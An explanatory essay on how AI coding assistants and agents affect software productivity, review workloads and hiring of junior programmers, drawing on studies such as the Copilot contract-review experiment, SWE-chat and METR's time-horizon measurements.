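Narayanan and Kapoor cite this study for eight times the code and 30 per cent more releases, but those figures come from different columns. Eight times the code goes with 20 per cent more releases, and seventeen times the code with 30 per cent more, so the correct figures make their point stronger.

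There are reasons to be cautious about the top and bottom of the table. Agents write wordy code, which inflates the number of lines. The study averages each developer's percentage change, so people who did very little before count as much as full-time professionals. Working alongside an agent more than tripled commits among the least active quarter of developers and raised them by 62 per cent among the most active. Developers may also adopt a new tool during a busy spell. To check this, Demirer and colleagues looked at Docker, a tool for packaging software that involves no AI. Its adopters made 23 per cent more commits, some of which may be a real benefit of Docker, but this is far less than the 109 per cent increase with agents. Releases are hard to compare because one can contain a single feature or twenty. A team that ships on the first of every month will look no more productive however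 much it adds. The Jellyfish data are better here because they count issues.

The study also fits a small model to the autocomplete column. If the output of one stage grows *A* times while people do the same amount of work at the next stage, output there grows by a factor of

(0.75 × *A*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The 0.75 measures how much each stage depends on the output of the previous one. The power of −3 reflects an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, meaning that extra code is a very poor substitute for human work on that code. With 3.3 times as many lines, the formula gives 1.54 times as many changed files, close to the 1.5 in the table. With unlimited code it gives only 1.59. If the calculation is carried through all five later stages, unlimited code raises releases by about 9 per cent, no more than the increase autocomplete users achieved.

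Releases rose more among people working with agents, by 20 per cent, which fits the model only if agents also help with the later stages. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages as the tools improve, and that the gap between code and releases may narrow. This is harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor, who use the same study to argue that the outer layers of the work resist automation.

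The 9 per cent ceiling is also much lower than the 67 per cent gain in the example week, and the difference is instructive. In the example, the programmer spends the time she saves on deciding and checking. The model holds the human work at every later stage fixed, as if she spent the saved hours producing still more code. Real developers seem to have been closer to the second case, at least in their first thirty weeks. (The model fits two numbers to five data points, and Demirer and colleagues call it highly stylised, so nobody should lean on the exact ceiling.)

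Deciding what to build is harder to measure than review, but app store data offer a hint. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 by April 2026. The share that received fewer than ten ratings in their first three months rose from 79 to 86 per cent. Easier coding seems to have let people build many apps that few others wanted, but good apps may also be harder to find among so many, and the data can't separate these two explanations.

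Anthropic appears to have got much further, reporting that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Merged code has already passed whatever review the company requires. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done, whichever standard economic model one uses. Others at METR disagree. It is doubtful that the new code is as concise, because agents inflate line counts elsewhere, and Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that its research was not yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

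### What people keep of the agents' code

Records of finished work show that review takes longer, but they don't show what people do with the agents' output. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to log their work with coding agents. The researchers replayed every edit in order and marked who wrote each line, so they could see which of the agent's lines reached a commit.

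About 59 per cent of the code that agents wrote survived. Developers deleted 30 per cent, and the agents rewrote most of the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor quote 44 per cent, the figure from the first release of the data in April 2026. The increase over five months may mean that agents got better. It may also reflect a different group of users, since the number of code projects in the data rose from 205 to 707 and other agents joined Claude Code, which had accounted for 85 per cent of the sessions.

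The main expense in throwing away two in five lines of AI-written code is the time somebody spends deciding which ones to discard, since the lines themselves cost almost nothing. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted the agent or objected to its work after half of their prompts, while the agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3 per cent of its turns. The most common specific request was for help understanding existing code (18 per cent of prompts), ahead of writing new code (12 per cent). This fits the idea that understanding code is a limit on output, and shows that programmers are using AI to ease that limit.

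Letting the agent write nearly all the code did not save time either. In sessions where the agent wrote more than 99 per cent of the committed code, each hundred lines took a median of 10.7 minutes, against 5.5 minutes when the developer and the agent shared the writing. An automatic scanner also found 0.47 new security flaws per thousand lines in these hands-off commits, compared with 0.12 in commits that people wrote alone. That is a ratio of about four to one, down from the nine to one that Narayanan and Kapoor cite. Even so, hands-off sessions grew from under a fifth of the total in February to over half in recent months, so many developers presumably accept these drawbacks.

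The developers are volunteers working in public, and about 16 per cent of the sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool. The data also leave out sessions that a developer abandoned altogether, which makes the agents look better than they are.

### When nobody checks the steps in between

The argument so far assumes that every unit of AI output needs its own share of human review, so review must eventually become the bottleneck. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, by Mert Demirer and a different team, drops that assumption. Demirer and colleagues describe a data scientist who defines a question, fetches data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. If AI does the middle three steps one after another, the data scientist checks only the report. Adding a step to the chain then requires no extra checking, but it lowers the chance that the whole chain succeeds.

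A simplified example with invented numbers shows how much checking time depends on an AI agent's reliability. Suppose the agent does three steps, each check takes a person half an hour, and the agent redoes the checked work whenever a check fails. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, checking every step takes 3 × 30/*p* minutes on average. Checking only the end takes 30/*p*³ minutes on average, because all three steps must succeed in the same attempt.

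| Chance that each step succeeds | Minutes spent checking every step | Minutes spent checking only the end |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 180 | 240 |
| 70% | 129 | 87 |
| 90% | 100 | 41 |
| 99% | 91 | 31 |

A sensible firm checks each of the three steps when the agent's success rate is below about 58 per cent, and makes only one check when it is higher. Human review therefore falls from 180 minutes at a success rate of 50 per cent to 41 minutes at 90 per cent, even though no AI does any of the reviewing. In the full model, a firm may benefit little from several rounds of better AI and then reorganise its work abruptly once longer chains become worthwhile.

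Checking only the finished software can miss faults that checks along the way would have caught. Somebody testing the reminder feature can see whether the text message arrives, but not that the program loses an appointment when two receptionists save at the same moment. To find faults like that, she has to read the code or write a test that looks for them. InfoQ describes a compromise proposed by Agoda, called "grey box", in which people remain responsible for specification and verification but not for each line. It falls between reading every line ("white box"), which is unworkable when agents produce thousands of lines an hour, and shipping whatever the agents produce ("black box"), which is too brittle for systems with many users.

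### Lasting limits or the cost of adjusting

If firms can choose how much to check, some of the gap between code written and software released may be temporary. New technology often raises productivity only after firms change their routines, and measured output can stall or dip in the meantime. Economists call this the productivity J-curve. In the chaining model, a firm first fits AI into its existing jobs and only later redraws them.

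Josh King, chief technology officer of the AI firm &above, describes that kind of change in LeadDev. Projects that used to have three or four open pull requests now have more than twenty, and review takes up about half of a developer's job. King complains that many teams still treat review as the last step instead of the main constraint on delivery. His firm has reorganised how it evaluates and tests code, and he thinks the open question is whether other organisations can adapt quickly enough. He sells AI to businesses, so he has reason to be hopeful, but his numbers match what Chen and Stratton found.

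Alex Ewerlöf, an engineer who builds products with language models, thinks the limits are permanent. In *Coding is NOT solved* (2026), he argues that most of the cost of software has always come from maintenance, security and keeping systems running, rather than from writing code. He also argues that a person has to answer for the result because nobody can punish an AI, and that people can't answer for something they don't understand. He accepts that people needn't read the code of a personal tool or a quick prototype, but thinks they must read the code used in hospitals, banks and aircraft.

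Ewerlöf's argument about accountability is stronger than his claim that language models don't write decent code, which is hard to reconcile with how much of it the leading AI companies now ship. But he also says that the amount of checking a system needs depends partly on how well engineers contain a failure and how soon they notice one, and a company can improve both. If the reminder service can't change the appointment records, and an alarm goes off when messages stop, the company can safely read less of the service's code. So even on his account, engineers can review less code per feature without anyone giving up responsibility.

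A third possibility is that today's AI is not good enough, and that the gap will close as models improve, whether or not firms reorganise. The three explanations overlap and could all be partly true, but they lead to different predictions.

| If the cause is | The gap between code and releases should |
|---|---|
| Slow adjustment by firms | shrink with time since adoption, even if the AI stays the same |
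| Weak AI | shrink when a better model comes out, for old and new users at once |
| Lasting human limits | persist through both |

There is a little evidence on the first two. In the GitHub study, Demirer and colleagues followed people who took up Claude Code within three weeks of its launch. The effect on their commits levelled off through the summer and autumn of 2025, then rose sharply when a much better model, Opus 4.5, came out that November. Early users of autocomplete, whose model did not change during the study, showed no such rise. That suggests better AI mattered more than practice. However, the study measured commits by individuals, while the adjustment explanation is about releases by companies. In a recent experiment that the chaining paper cites, Kim and colleagues gave start-ups the same tools and training and varied only what the founders learned about reorganising production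 around AI. The results support the older finding that information technology benefits firms mainly when they reorganise.

The Jellyfish data stop in March 2026, roughly a year after agents came into wide use, which is too soon to see a slow adjustment finish. With another two years of records, researchers could compare firms that adopted agents in 2025 with firms that adopted them in 2026, measuring both groups in the same month and while using the same models. If the earlier adopters finish more issues per engineer, the difference came from time and reorganisation.

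They would also need two figures that counts of issues and releases leave out. One is the hours people spend deciding and reviewing for each feature that ships, which is where the three explanations differ. The other is the number of faults found after release, because a team can ship faster by reviewing less and leaving customers to find the faults. Companies founded since agents became common would make a useful comparison, as they have no old routines to change. If they spend as long deciding and checking as other companies, with no fewer faults, slow adjustment can't be the reason.

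## Who gets hired, and who learns the trade

When AI reduces the number of programmers by slowing hiring, which Jerome called constructive displacement, a company's headcount changes slowly. The average firm in the largest study of the subject has 823 technical workers and hires about 18 a month. A 7.6 per cent fall in hiring would mean 16 fewer hires in a year, leaving the firm with about 2 per cent fewer technical staff than it would otherwise have had. Chen and Stratton could not rule out a 10 per cent fall in engineering jobs, so they could not have detected a change that small. Economists who study hiring itself can see more, and most of their findings concern beginners.

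### A natural experiment in buying Copilot

*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) follows 5,414 multinational firms that employ 38 per cent of the US programming workforce. All of them paid for GitHub before it began selling its coding assistant, Copilot, to companies in January 2023. By mid-2025, 62 per cent had bought Copilot.

Comparing the buyers with the other firms would be misleading, because the buyers were larger and were hiring faster before Copilot existed. Raymond and Dillon instead used the dates of firms' GitHub contract reviews, which led some firms to buy earlier for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans. At a big company, lawyers, security staff and the purchasing department have to approve a new tool, and they already meet on a fixed schedule to review the GitHub contract. A firm with a review in February 2023 could consider Copilot at that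 meeting, while a firm with a review in November had to arrange a special one or wait. The firms had fixed these dates before Copilot went on sale, so the schedule works as a natural experiment, in which circumstances sort firms roughly as a coin toss would.

A year after their review, firms were about 19 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs, and they were hiring 7.6 per cent fewer technical workers a month. If the review affected hiring only by getting firms to buy Copilot, the whole fall must come from the one firm in five whose decision it changed, so hiring at those firms must have fallen by about five times as much. The calculation uses logarithms, so the answer is 34 per cent rather than 39. Counting hires by quarter instead of by month gives 29 per cent, the study's headline figure, or about 39 technical hires a quarter instead of 55.

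The 29 per cent fall is a rough estimate. Its margin of error runs from a fall of 61 per cent to a rise of 9 per cent, so on its own it is consistent with no change. The 7.6 per cent figure is more secure, but only just statistically significant.

Several checks support the design. Contract reviews before Copilot's launch had no effect on technical hiring, so annual budgeting doesn't explain the fall. Reviews after the launch didn't affect the hiring of accountants, which a general hiring freeze would have reduced. Firms also don't seem to have bought Copilot in anticipation of a review, since about 4 per cent of those without it bought it each month until the share jumped in the month of the review. Firms with early reviews were larger, because GitHub's sales teams had signed up the biggest customers early in the year, but allowing for size hardly changed the results.

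Raymond and Dillon found no rise in the number of technical workers leaving. Firms advertised 14 per cent fewer technical jobs and filled them as quickly as before, which suggests that they wanted fewer people and weren't struggling to hire. But the evidence on departures rules out only a rise of more than about 12 per cent among all reviewed firms. With the same fivefold scaling, that limit becomes roughly 75 per cent for the firms that bought Copilot because of their review.

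### Fewer juniors in the coding jobs

Raymond and Dillon count interns, trainees and early-career staff as junior, and everyone above them as experienced. To measure how much coding each type of job involved, they had a language model read LinkedIn users' descriptions of jobs started before Copilot's launch. Work that Copilot could help with made up 47 per cent of a software engineer's described duties, 19 per cent of an infrastructure engineer's and 5 per cent of a design engineer's.

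Hiring fell in junior, code-heavy jobs, but neither a job's seniority nor its coding content predicted the fall on its own. Among firms that bought Copilot because of their review, hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40 per cent, with no clear change for experienced software engineers or for systems and infrastructure engineers. The table gives Raymond and Dillon's estimates of how the make-up of hiring changed at those firms. The code-heavy jobs are software, data and quality-assurance engineering and application development.

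| Share of technical hires | Before Copilot | With Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Juniors, among hires into code-heavy jobs | 57% | 45% |
| Juniors, among hires into other technical jobs | 54% | 68% |
| Code-heavy jobs, among junior hires | 72% | 52% |
| Code-heavy jobs, among experienced hires | 69% | 74% |

Experiments on individual programmers usually find that AI speeds up beginners the most, yet firms hire fewer of them. Raymond and Dillon suggest that this is because juniors typically get well-defined coding tasks that somebody else can specify and check, so an experienced colleague can do them with Copilot instead of handing them over. Experienced engineers also code, but their coding is hard to separate from designing systems, answering for results and coordinating with other teams. Gans found something similar when he let firms choose which tasks go into each job.

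Firms kept hiring experienced software engineers in similar numbers, but became choosier. In the third and fourth quarters after a review, new experienced hires averaged 1.3 more years since their first degree and were 4.7 percentage points more likely to have a master's degree or doctorate. Outside hiring of experienced engineers fell by about 13 per cent, while moves within the firm held steady. The qualifications of newly hired juniors didn't change.

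In these years, Copilot completed lines of code and answered questions in a chat window. The data end in June 2025, before coding agents were widespread. According to Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026), GitHub reported in October 2026 that agents were involved in one in three pull requests, up from fewer than one in ten a year earlier. Agents can do longer tasks, so they could reduce junior hiring further or start to affect experienced engineers. But some firms may have cut hiring because they expected more from Copilot than it delivered, and those firms could start hiring again.

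The effects at firms that adopt AI also may not hold for the whole economy. A graduate whom one firm turns down may find work at a smaller company, at one that adopts AI later, or in a related technical role, which would make the national loss smaller. But hiring may also fall at rivals that lose customers to the adopters, the problem Jerome described for factories. The study covers large companies with an average age of 47 years, and start-ups may behave quite differently.

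### Young workers, senior workers and coders as a whole

The best-known study of AI and young workers, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from ADP, a company that handles pay for firms with more than 26 million American workers. It ranks occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could help with. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as much as in the rest. That gap was 15 per cent in July 2025.

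Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4 per cent. The shortfall comes from reduced hiring, as in the Copilot study, since young workers in the most exposed occupations are no more likely to leave their jobs than before. The declines are also steeper in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them than in those where they mostly use it as a collaborator.

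Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused, partly because exposed occupations employ many more graduates. When the economists allow for education, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations shrinks from 18 to 9 percentage points. This could be because graduates have had a bad few years for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. It could also be because AI is good at what people learn at college, in which case allowing for education hides part of AI's effect.

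The payroll firms may also not be typical. In the ADP data, young workers in the most exposed occupations fell 13 percentage points behind those in the least exposed ones between 2022 and 2024. In a large government survey they fell only 2 points behind, which is too little to distinguish from zero. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), by the same economists, attributes the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration. Most programmers work in other sectors, so the discrepancy may matter less for them.

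The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* tracks the same payroll data every month. Its July 2026 release shows that employment among software developers fell substantially at ages 22 to 25, fell modestly in the next age groups and grew among older developers.

In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger looked at seniority directly instead of using age. They used American résumés and job advertisements to compare firms advertising for people to bring generative AI into their work with firms that weren't. Junior employment fell behind at the firms adopting AI, while senior employment kept growing. The cause was again slower hiring rather than more departures. Since the firms chose to adopt AI, their overall growth may have differed for other reasons, but that difference would not by itself explain why junior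 and senior employment diverged within the same firms.

The Federal Reserve study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, Crane and Soto's *AI and Coder Employment* (2026), covers coders of all ages. It defines coders as people in occupations where programming is an important skill, a group of about 5.7 million that also includes network administrators and database managers. Coder employment grew about 4.9 per cent a year before ChatGPT and about 1 per cent a year afterwards.

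Some of that slowdown could have come from slower growth in the industries that employ coders, so Crane and Soto calculated how many coders there would be if each industry had kept the same proportion of them. Since November 2022, coder employment has grown about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than that benchmark, which implies roughly 500,000 fewer coding jobs after three years than there would otherwise have been. Crane and Soto caution that this doesn't mean AI has put 500,000 people out of work, since most of them would have found other jobs, and AI may be creating work that they can't count with this method.

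This result is less certain than it looks as a single number. Coders were already falling behind the same benchmark by about 1 percentage point a year before ChatGPT. When Crane and Soto made the group of coders about a quarter larger or smaller, most estimates stayed negative, but about half were no longer statistically significant. A formal test dated the change in trend to June 2022, five months before ChatGPT, although on a graph the gap doesn't widen much until mid-2024. Crane and Soto think the test probably picked up the end of the pandemic rather than the arrival of ChatGPT.

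### Why the results differ

The slump in software employment started too early for AI to explain all of it. Raymond and Dillon find that technical hiring began falling ten months before companies could buy Copilot. The industry faced other pressures at about the time ChatGPT appeared. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, which made it more expensive to pay staff now for products that earn money later. Technology firms had also hired heavily during the pandemic, when people spent more time online, and demand fell back as offices and shops reopened. From 2022, American firms had to spread the tax deduction for software development over five years instead of taking it at once.

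Crane and Soto report that by 2025, employment in industries with many coders was about what their pre-pandemic growth would have predicted, given how other industries had developed. This fits a return to normal after over-hiring. But the share of coders within those industries fell, which industry-wide over-hiring would not explain.

Interest rates are a weaker explanation for the trouble of young workers specifically. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that occupations sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI, and adjusting for this sensitivity barely changes their estimates. The gap also kept widening after rates had peaked. Over-hiring during the pandemic accounts for part of the fall, since young people in exposed occupations had pulled about 13 percentage points ahead by mid-2020. They have fallen about 30 points since then, which leaves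 them about 17 points below where they were in 2018 and 2019. The dashboard's researchers say the falls before 2024 probably had causes other than AI.

Remote work is another possible explanation, since it may make beginners harder to train and supervise. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that controlling for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI and employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to replicate that analysis with payroll records and still found the link, so the disagreement seems to come from the different data.

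The usual comparison of Copilot buyers with other firms, before and after ChatGPT, can suggest either that AI destroys jobs or that it creates them, depending on whether a researcher looks at hiring or at staff numbers. When Raymond and Dillon ran it on their own data, it showed hiring at the buyers falling by 10 per cent and their technical staff growing by 7 per cent. The buyers had hired a lot of people in 2021 and kept them, so their hiring then fell from a peak while their staff stayed large.

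Results also depend on whether a study covers all workers or only beginners. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no clear link between AI and total employment, and a British study that found exposed firms slowed their hiring, particularly of juniors. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) contrasts research that found higher employment in exposed sectors with research by Lee Tucker of the US Census Bureau that found less hiring of people early in their careers. These findings can all be true. People aged 22 to 25 held 7.4 per cent of the jobs in the payroll data, and a little over half of those jobs were in the more exposed occupations. A 19 per cent shortfall in the exposed jobs is quite serious for the people concerned, but it comes to less than 1 per cent of all employment and is easy to miss in a national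 total.

Researchers at the Dallas Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, find that young people entering the labour force in the occupations most exposed to AI are less likely to get work in their first month. The share who do has dropped by more than 3 percentage points since November 2023, while it has held steady in the least exposed occupations.

Raymond and Dillon also tried to estimate how much of the general slump Copilot caused. Average technical hiring at the firms they studied fell from 55.3 people a quarter in 2022 to 39.2 in 2024. This fall is also 29 per cent, but it is the change at all the firms, not the effect of Copilot. Copilot's share of it depends on how many firms responded as strongly as those that bought Copilot because of a review.

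| Assumption | Hires lost to Copilot, per firm per quarter | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Every firm responded like the average reviewed firm | 1.7 | 10% |
| Only buyers prompted by a review cut hiring | 3.0 | 19% |
| All buyers cut hiring as much as those prompted by a review | 8.1 | 51% |

The true figure could be higher than the one in the last row, since firms that bought without prompting could have responded more strongly. Even so, these figures suggest that AI has been one of several causes, and that at least half of the slump would probably have happened without it.

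### Job listings in late 2026

Job listings for software developers are recovering. Crane and Soto report that these listings on Indeed fell by more than half over 2022 and 2023 and then stayed mostly flat. Tech Times UK, citing figures that Indeed's research arm gave CNBC, reports that developer listings rose by almost 15 per cent between late February 2025 and October 2026, while listings for all jobs fell by 7 per cent. Developer listings were still 27.5 per cent below their pre-pandemic level, which implies they were about 37 per cent below it in late February 2025.

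Senior jobs made up 71 per cent of the growth in listings between May 2025 and May 2026. Jobs with AI in the title made up 37 per cent, and many of these must also be senior. Indeed's economist, Sneha Puri, said that employers still relied on developers to supervise automated coding, refine products and guide clients. The growth in senior listings matches the shift towards experienced staff in the Copilot study, although not every listing leads to a hire. AI makes listings easier to write, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an experiment in which it led employers to post more jobs that they were less serious about filling.

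The same article gives a second widely circulated figure, a fall of nearly 20 per cent since 2024 in the number of developers aged 22 to 25. It comes from Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2026, again by way of CNBC. This is a different measure from the 19 per cent in the payroll study, which is the gap between young people in exposed occupations and those in others. The sources may not be independent either, since Brynjolfsson was also an author of the 2025 edition of the index.

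### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Several companies made headlines in 2026 by announcing layoffs that they attributed to AI, though such announcements should be rare if AI's effect comes through hiring. The payments company Block announced 4,000 layoffs in February, and its founder, Jack Dorsey, said that AI made smaller teams possible. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under great financial pressure. Naoko Takeda, a data scientist who refused an offer of a 75 per cent pay rise to stay, wrote of "very limited gains in productivity".

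Snap, which makes Snapchat, laid off about 1,000 people in April, and its chief executive also gave AI as the main reason. But an activist investor had been campaigning for cost cuts, and 150 of the lost jobs were in the augmented-reality division, across many kinds of work. If AI had replaced programmers, the cuts should have fallen on programmers throughout the company. The software firm Intuit cut 3,000 jobs in May while announcing deals with Anthropic and OpenAI, so reporters connected the two. Its chief executive said that "none of it had to do with AI" and that the company had too many layers of management.

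Narayanan and Kapoor say they found the same pattern, which they call "AI washing", in every such story they examined. In one survey they cite, 59 per cent of American hiring managers admitted emphasising AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounded better than saying they lacked money. New York's layoff notices almost never mention AI, which fits that pattern.

A chief executive who credits AI in an announcement tells investors that the company is modern and will soon be more profitable, while employers have little reason to mention AI on a notice, so the truth could lie anywhere between what the announcements and the notices suggest. Hyman and colleagues, whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among graduates in AI-exposed work in California.

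A *Harvard Business Review* survey of more than 1,000 executives around the world complicates the idea of AI washing. Only 2 per cent had made large job cuts because of AI they were actually using, but 21 per cent had made large cuts in anticipation of what AI would do. Narayanan and Kapoor take the gap as evidence that executives believe misleading stories about AI. They may be right, but people who lose their jobs because of a mistaken forecast about AI have still lost them because of AI. Crane and Soto similarly argue that if firing people is expensive, a firm that expects AI to replace some of its staff soon may sensibly stop recruiting before it has seen any gain in productivity. Weak hiring is therefore poor evidence that AI can already do juniors' work.

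### Whether people still learn by coding

Employers gave junior programmers routine coding partly because it was inexpensive to delegate and partly because it taught them the trade. Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguish *codified* knowledge, which people can learn from books and courses, from *tacit* knowledge, which they pick up through practice and from more experienced colleagues. They suggest that AI substitutes for codified knowledge, which is most of what new graduates have, and complements tacit knowledge. Occupations that rely on tacit knowledge have seen faster growth in jobs for experienced workers, although this is only a correlation. If they are right, the jobs that are disappearing are the ones where people used to gain the knowledge that protects them from AI.

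Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested part of this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They gave 52 people who already used Python a task with an unfamiliar Python package, and half could ask an AI assistant for help. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The people who had used the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, with the widest gap on questions about finding faults in code. The AI users did not finish the task significantly faster.

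How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Those who asked it to explain things kept most of the learning, and those who had it write everything scored worst. But the participants chose their own approach, and the more curious ones may have asked more questions and would have learned more anyway. The experiment also covered only a single session, which is weak evidence about what a person learns in two years at work. A junior who learns less from each task but completes five times as many might still learn more overall. The weakness in finding faults is still worrying, because supervising an agent largely involves finding faults in someone else's code.

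Programmers report fewer chances to learn. Woollacott (2026), in *Organizations need to help developers grow alongside the technology*, describes a survey of 1,000 developers in five countries by the software company Adaptavist. Three in ten said AI was already harming their career progression, and respondents complained of too little hands-on learning. The survey covers only people who already have programming jobs, so it leaves out graduates who never got one.

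Agents also let people do work they never trained for, which could help beginners. Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, studied 5,346 developers on GitHub before and after they started using Anthropic's agent, Claude Code. In the month they started, the average number of programming languages they worked in rose by 2.5, from 0.9. The starting figure is below one presumably because some developers uploaded no code in some months. They also began using new languages about four times as often. The effect was strongest among specialists who had previously worked in only a few languages.

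Part of the jump must reflect why people installed the agent. Somebody who decides to write a phone app in an unfamiliar language may start using Claude Code for that project, and then the project explains both the new language and the new tool. Quispe and Xu accept this and don't claim to have shown cause and effect. About two-thirds of the increase remained when they left out every code change that listed the agent as a co-author, though developers may have had AI help with some of the others too.

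Quispe and Xu call the result "a production frontier, not a skill frontier". A Python specialist can now deliver a program in Rust, a quite different language, by directing an agent and checking the outcome, even if they couldn't write Rust alone. Knowing the details of one language therefore probably matters less than it did, which is bad for a graduate who has little else to offer, while a general understanding of how programs fail has become more important. Quispe and Xu build this into their model by assuming that an agent's work is worth nothing to a developer who can't specify or check it, so the model can't show how well a beginner would do.

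### Who pays for beginners

Companies could train juniors deliberately instead of letting them learn from routine work, but training costs money and the trained person can leave. The economist Gary Becker analysed this problem in the 1960s. If a skill is useful to many employers, as programming mostly is, a firm that pays for the training may lose the benefit, because a rival that trained nobody can afford to offer the trained worker more. Workers therefore tend to pay for such training themselves by accepting low wages while they learn.

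Suppose that at the company that makes software for vets, a junior earns £35,000 a year and takes up £15,000 worth of an experienced colleague's time. She writes simple features worth £45,000 a year, so the company loses £5,000 a year on her, or £10,000 over two years. From her third year, her work is worth £70,000 a year and the company pays her £62,000, so it recovers the £10,000 in fifteen months if she stays.

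If her experienced colleague can get the same simple features from an agent for £10,000, the junior's work is worth only that much, and the company loses £40,000 a year on her. Recovering the £80,000 at £8,000 a year would take ten years, and a rival could offer her £69,000 long before then. Becker's solution doesn't work either, because the company would lose £5,000 a year on her even if she worked for nothing. These figures are invented, but they show how routine work used to pay for training without anybody having to decide to pay for it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite theoretical work by Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo on much the same mechanism, in which AI takes over the easily checked tasks that used to justify hiring beginners.

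The example assumes that the junior does the same work as before and needs as much help. If she has an agent too, she might build things that used to need an experienced engineer, and she can ask it many of the questions that took up her colleague's time. If this raises the value of her work to £40,000 and cuts the cost of supervising her to £5,000, the firm breaks even on her from the start. The fall in junior hiring suggests that most firms don't yet expect this, at least with coding assistants. Firms that keep their staff for a long time also have more reason to train. Raymond and Dillon found that adopting firms cut outside recruitment of experienced engineers but kept up internal moves. This suggests that knowledge of a company's own systems, which is of little use to a rival, has become more valuable.

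If employers hire fewer juniors, they won't run short of experienced engineers for years. Suppose an industry hires 100 juniors a year, who spend five years learning and then twenty years as experienced engineers, so it has 2,000 experienced engineers at any time. If it cuts junior hiring by 40 per cent, it will still have 2,000 five years later. After that the number falls by 40 a year, so ten years after the cut the industry is short of 200, or a tenth. If employers notice then and go back to hiring 100 juniors a year, the shortage will keep growing for another five years, to 400, because the new juniors take that long to train.

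Raymond and Dillon both raise the possibility that hiring too few juniors now could leave firms short of senior staff later and make them change course. Experienced engineers would then earn more, so more people would pay for their own training, as doctors and lawyers do, and governments might subsidise it. But any one company can hope that others will do the training, and a company that expects AI to do its senior engineers' work within ten years has no reason to train anyone. If that forecast is wrong, the company will find out too late to train replacements.

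## Whether AI will take over the judgement as well

Whether AI will soon do senior engineers' work also determines how far the excavator comparison can go, because Autor's argument depends on the operator keeping a skill, choosing where to dig, that the machine never learns. The argument that programmers will not keep that protection has four steps:

1. Automating code makes the remaining tasks more valuable only while AI does those tasks badly or not at all.
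2. The remaining tasks are mostly planning, reviewing and choosing, and AI is getting better at all of them.
3. The more employers pay for those tasks, the more they would save by automating them, and automating the last one saves the whole wage.
4. Once AI does them as well as an experienced engineer for less money, the engineer is in the hand digger's position, however good the years in between were.

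Few economists would disagree with the logic. The dispute is over whether AI is getting better at judgement and how soon it might match people's.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is the most widely quoted measure of how much work AI can do alone. METR estimates how long a skilled person needs for each of a couple of hundred software and research tasks, and then has an AI agent try them all. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the researchers then fit a logistic curve to the results, which amounts to

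*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours, and *k* sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon *h* is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Both *t* and *h* are measured in human working time, so an agent with a horizon of 27 hours may finish a 27-hour task in only one or two.

According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), GPT-4 had a time horizon (the length of task a model has an even chance of completing) of about three and a half minutes in 2023, and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 5.3 hours in late 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, with horizons doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, AI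 would have an even chance at a task that takes a working month (about 167 hours) by September 2027, and at one that takes a working year by autumn 2028. Hinton's expectation that AI would manage month-long software tasks within a few years of 2025 would then be about right or slightly cautious.

The individual time horizons are uncertain. In the January version of the test, 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. The doubling time also depended on the year from which it was measured. It was about seven months from 2019, a little over four from 2023 and about three from 2024.

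The trend holds up better. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but with a doubling time of 3.6 months, that error would move the date when AI can do a month-long task by only a little over four months. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave its harder tasks to its stronger testers, those tasks look shorter than they are, and AI has been improving faster than the chart shows.

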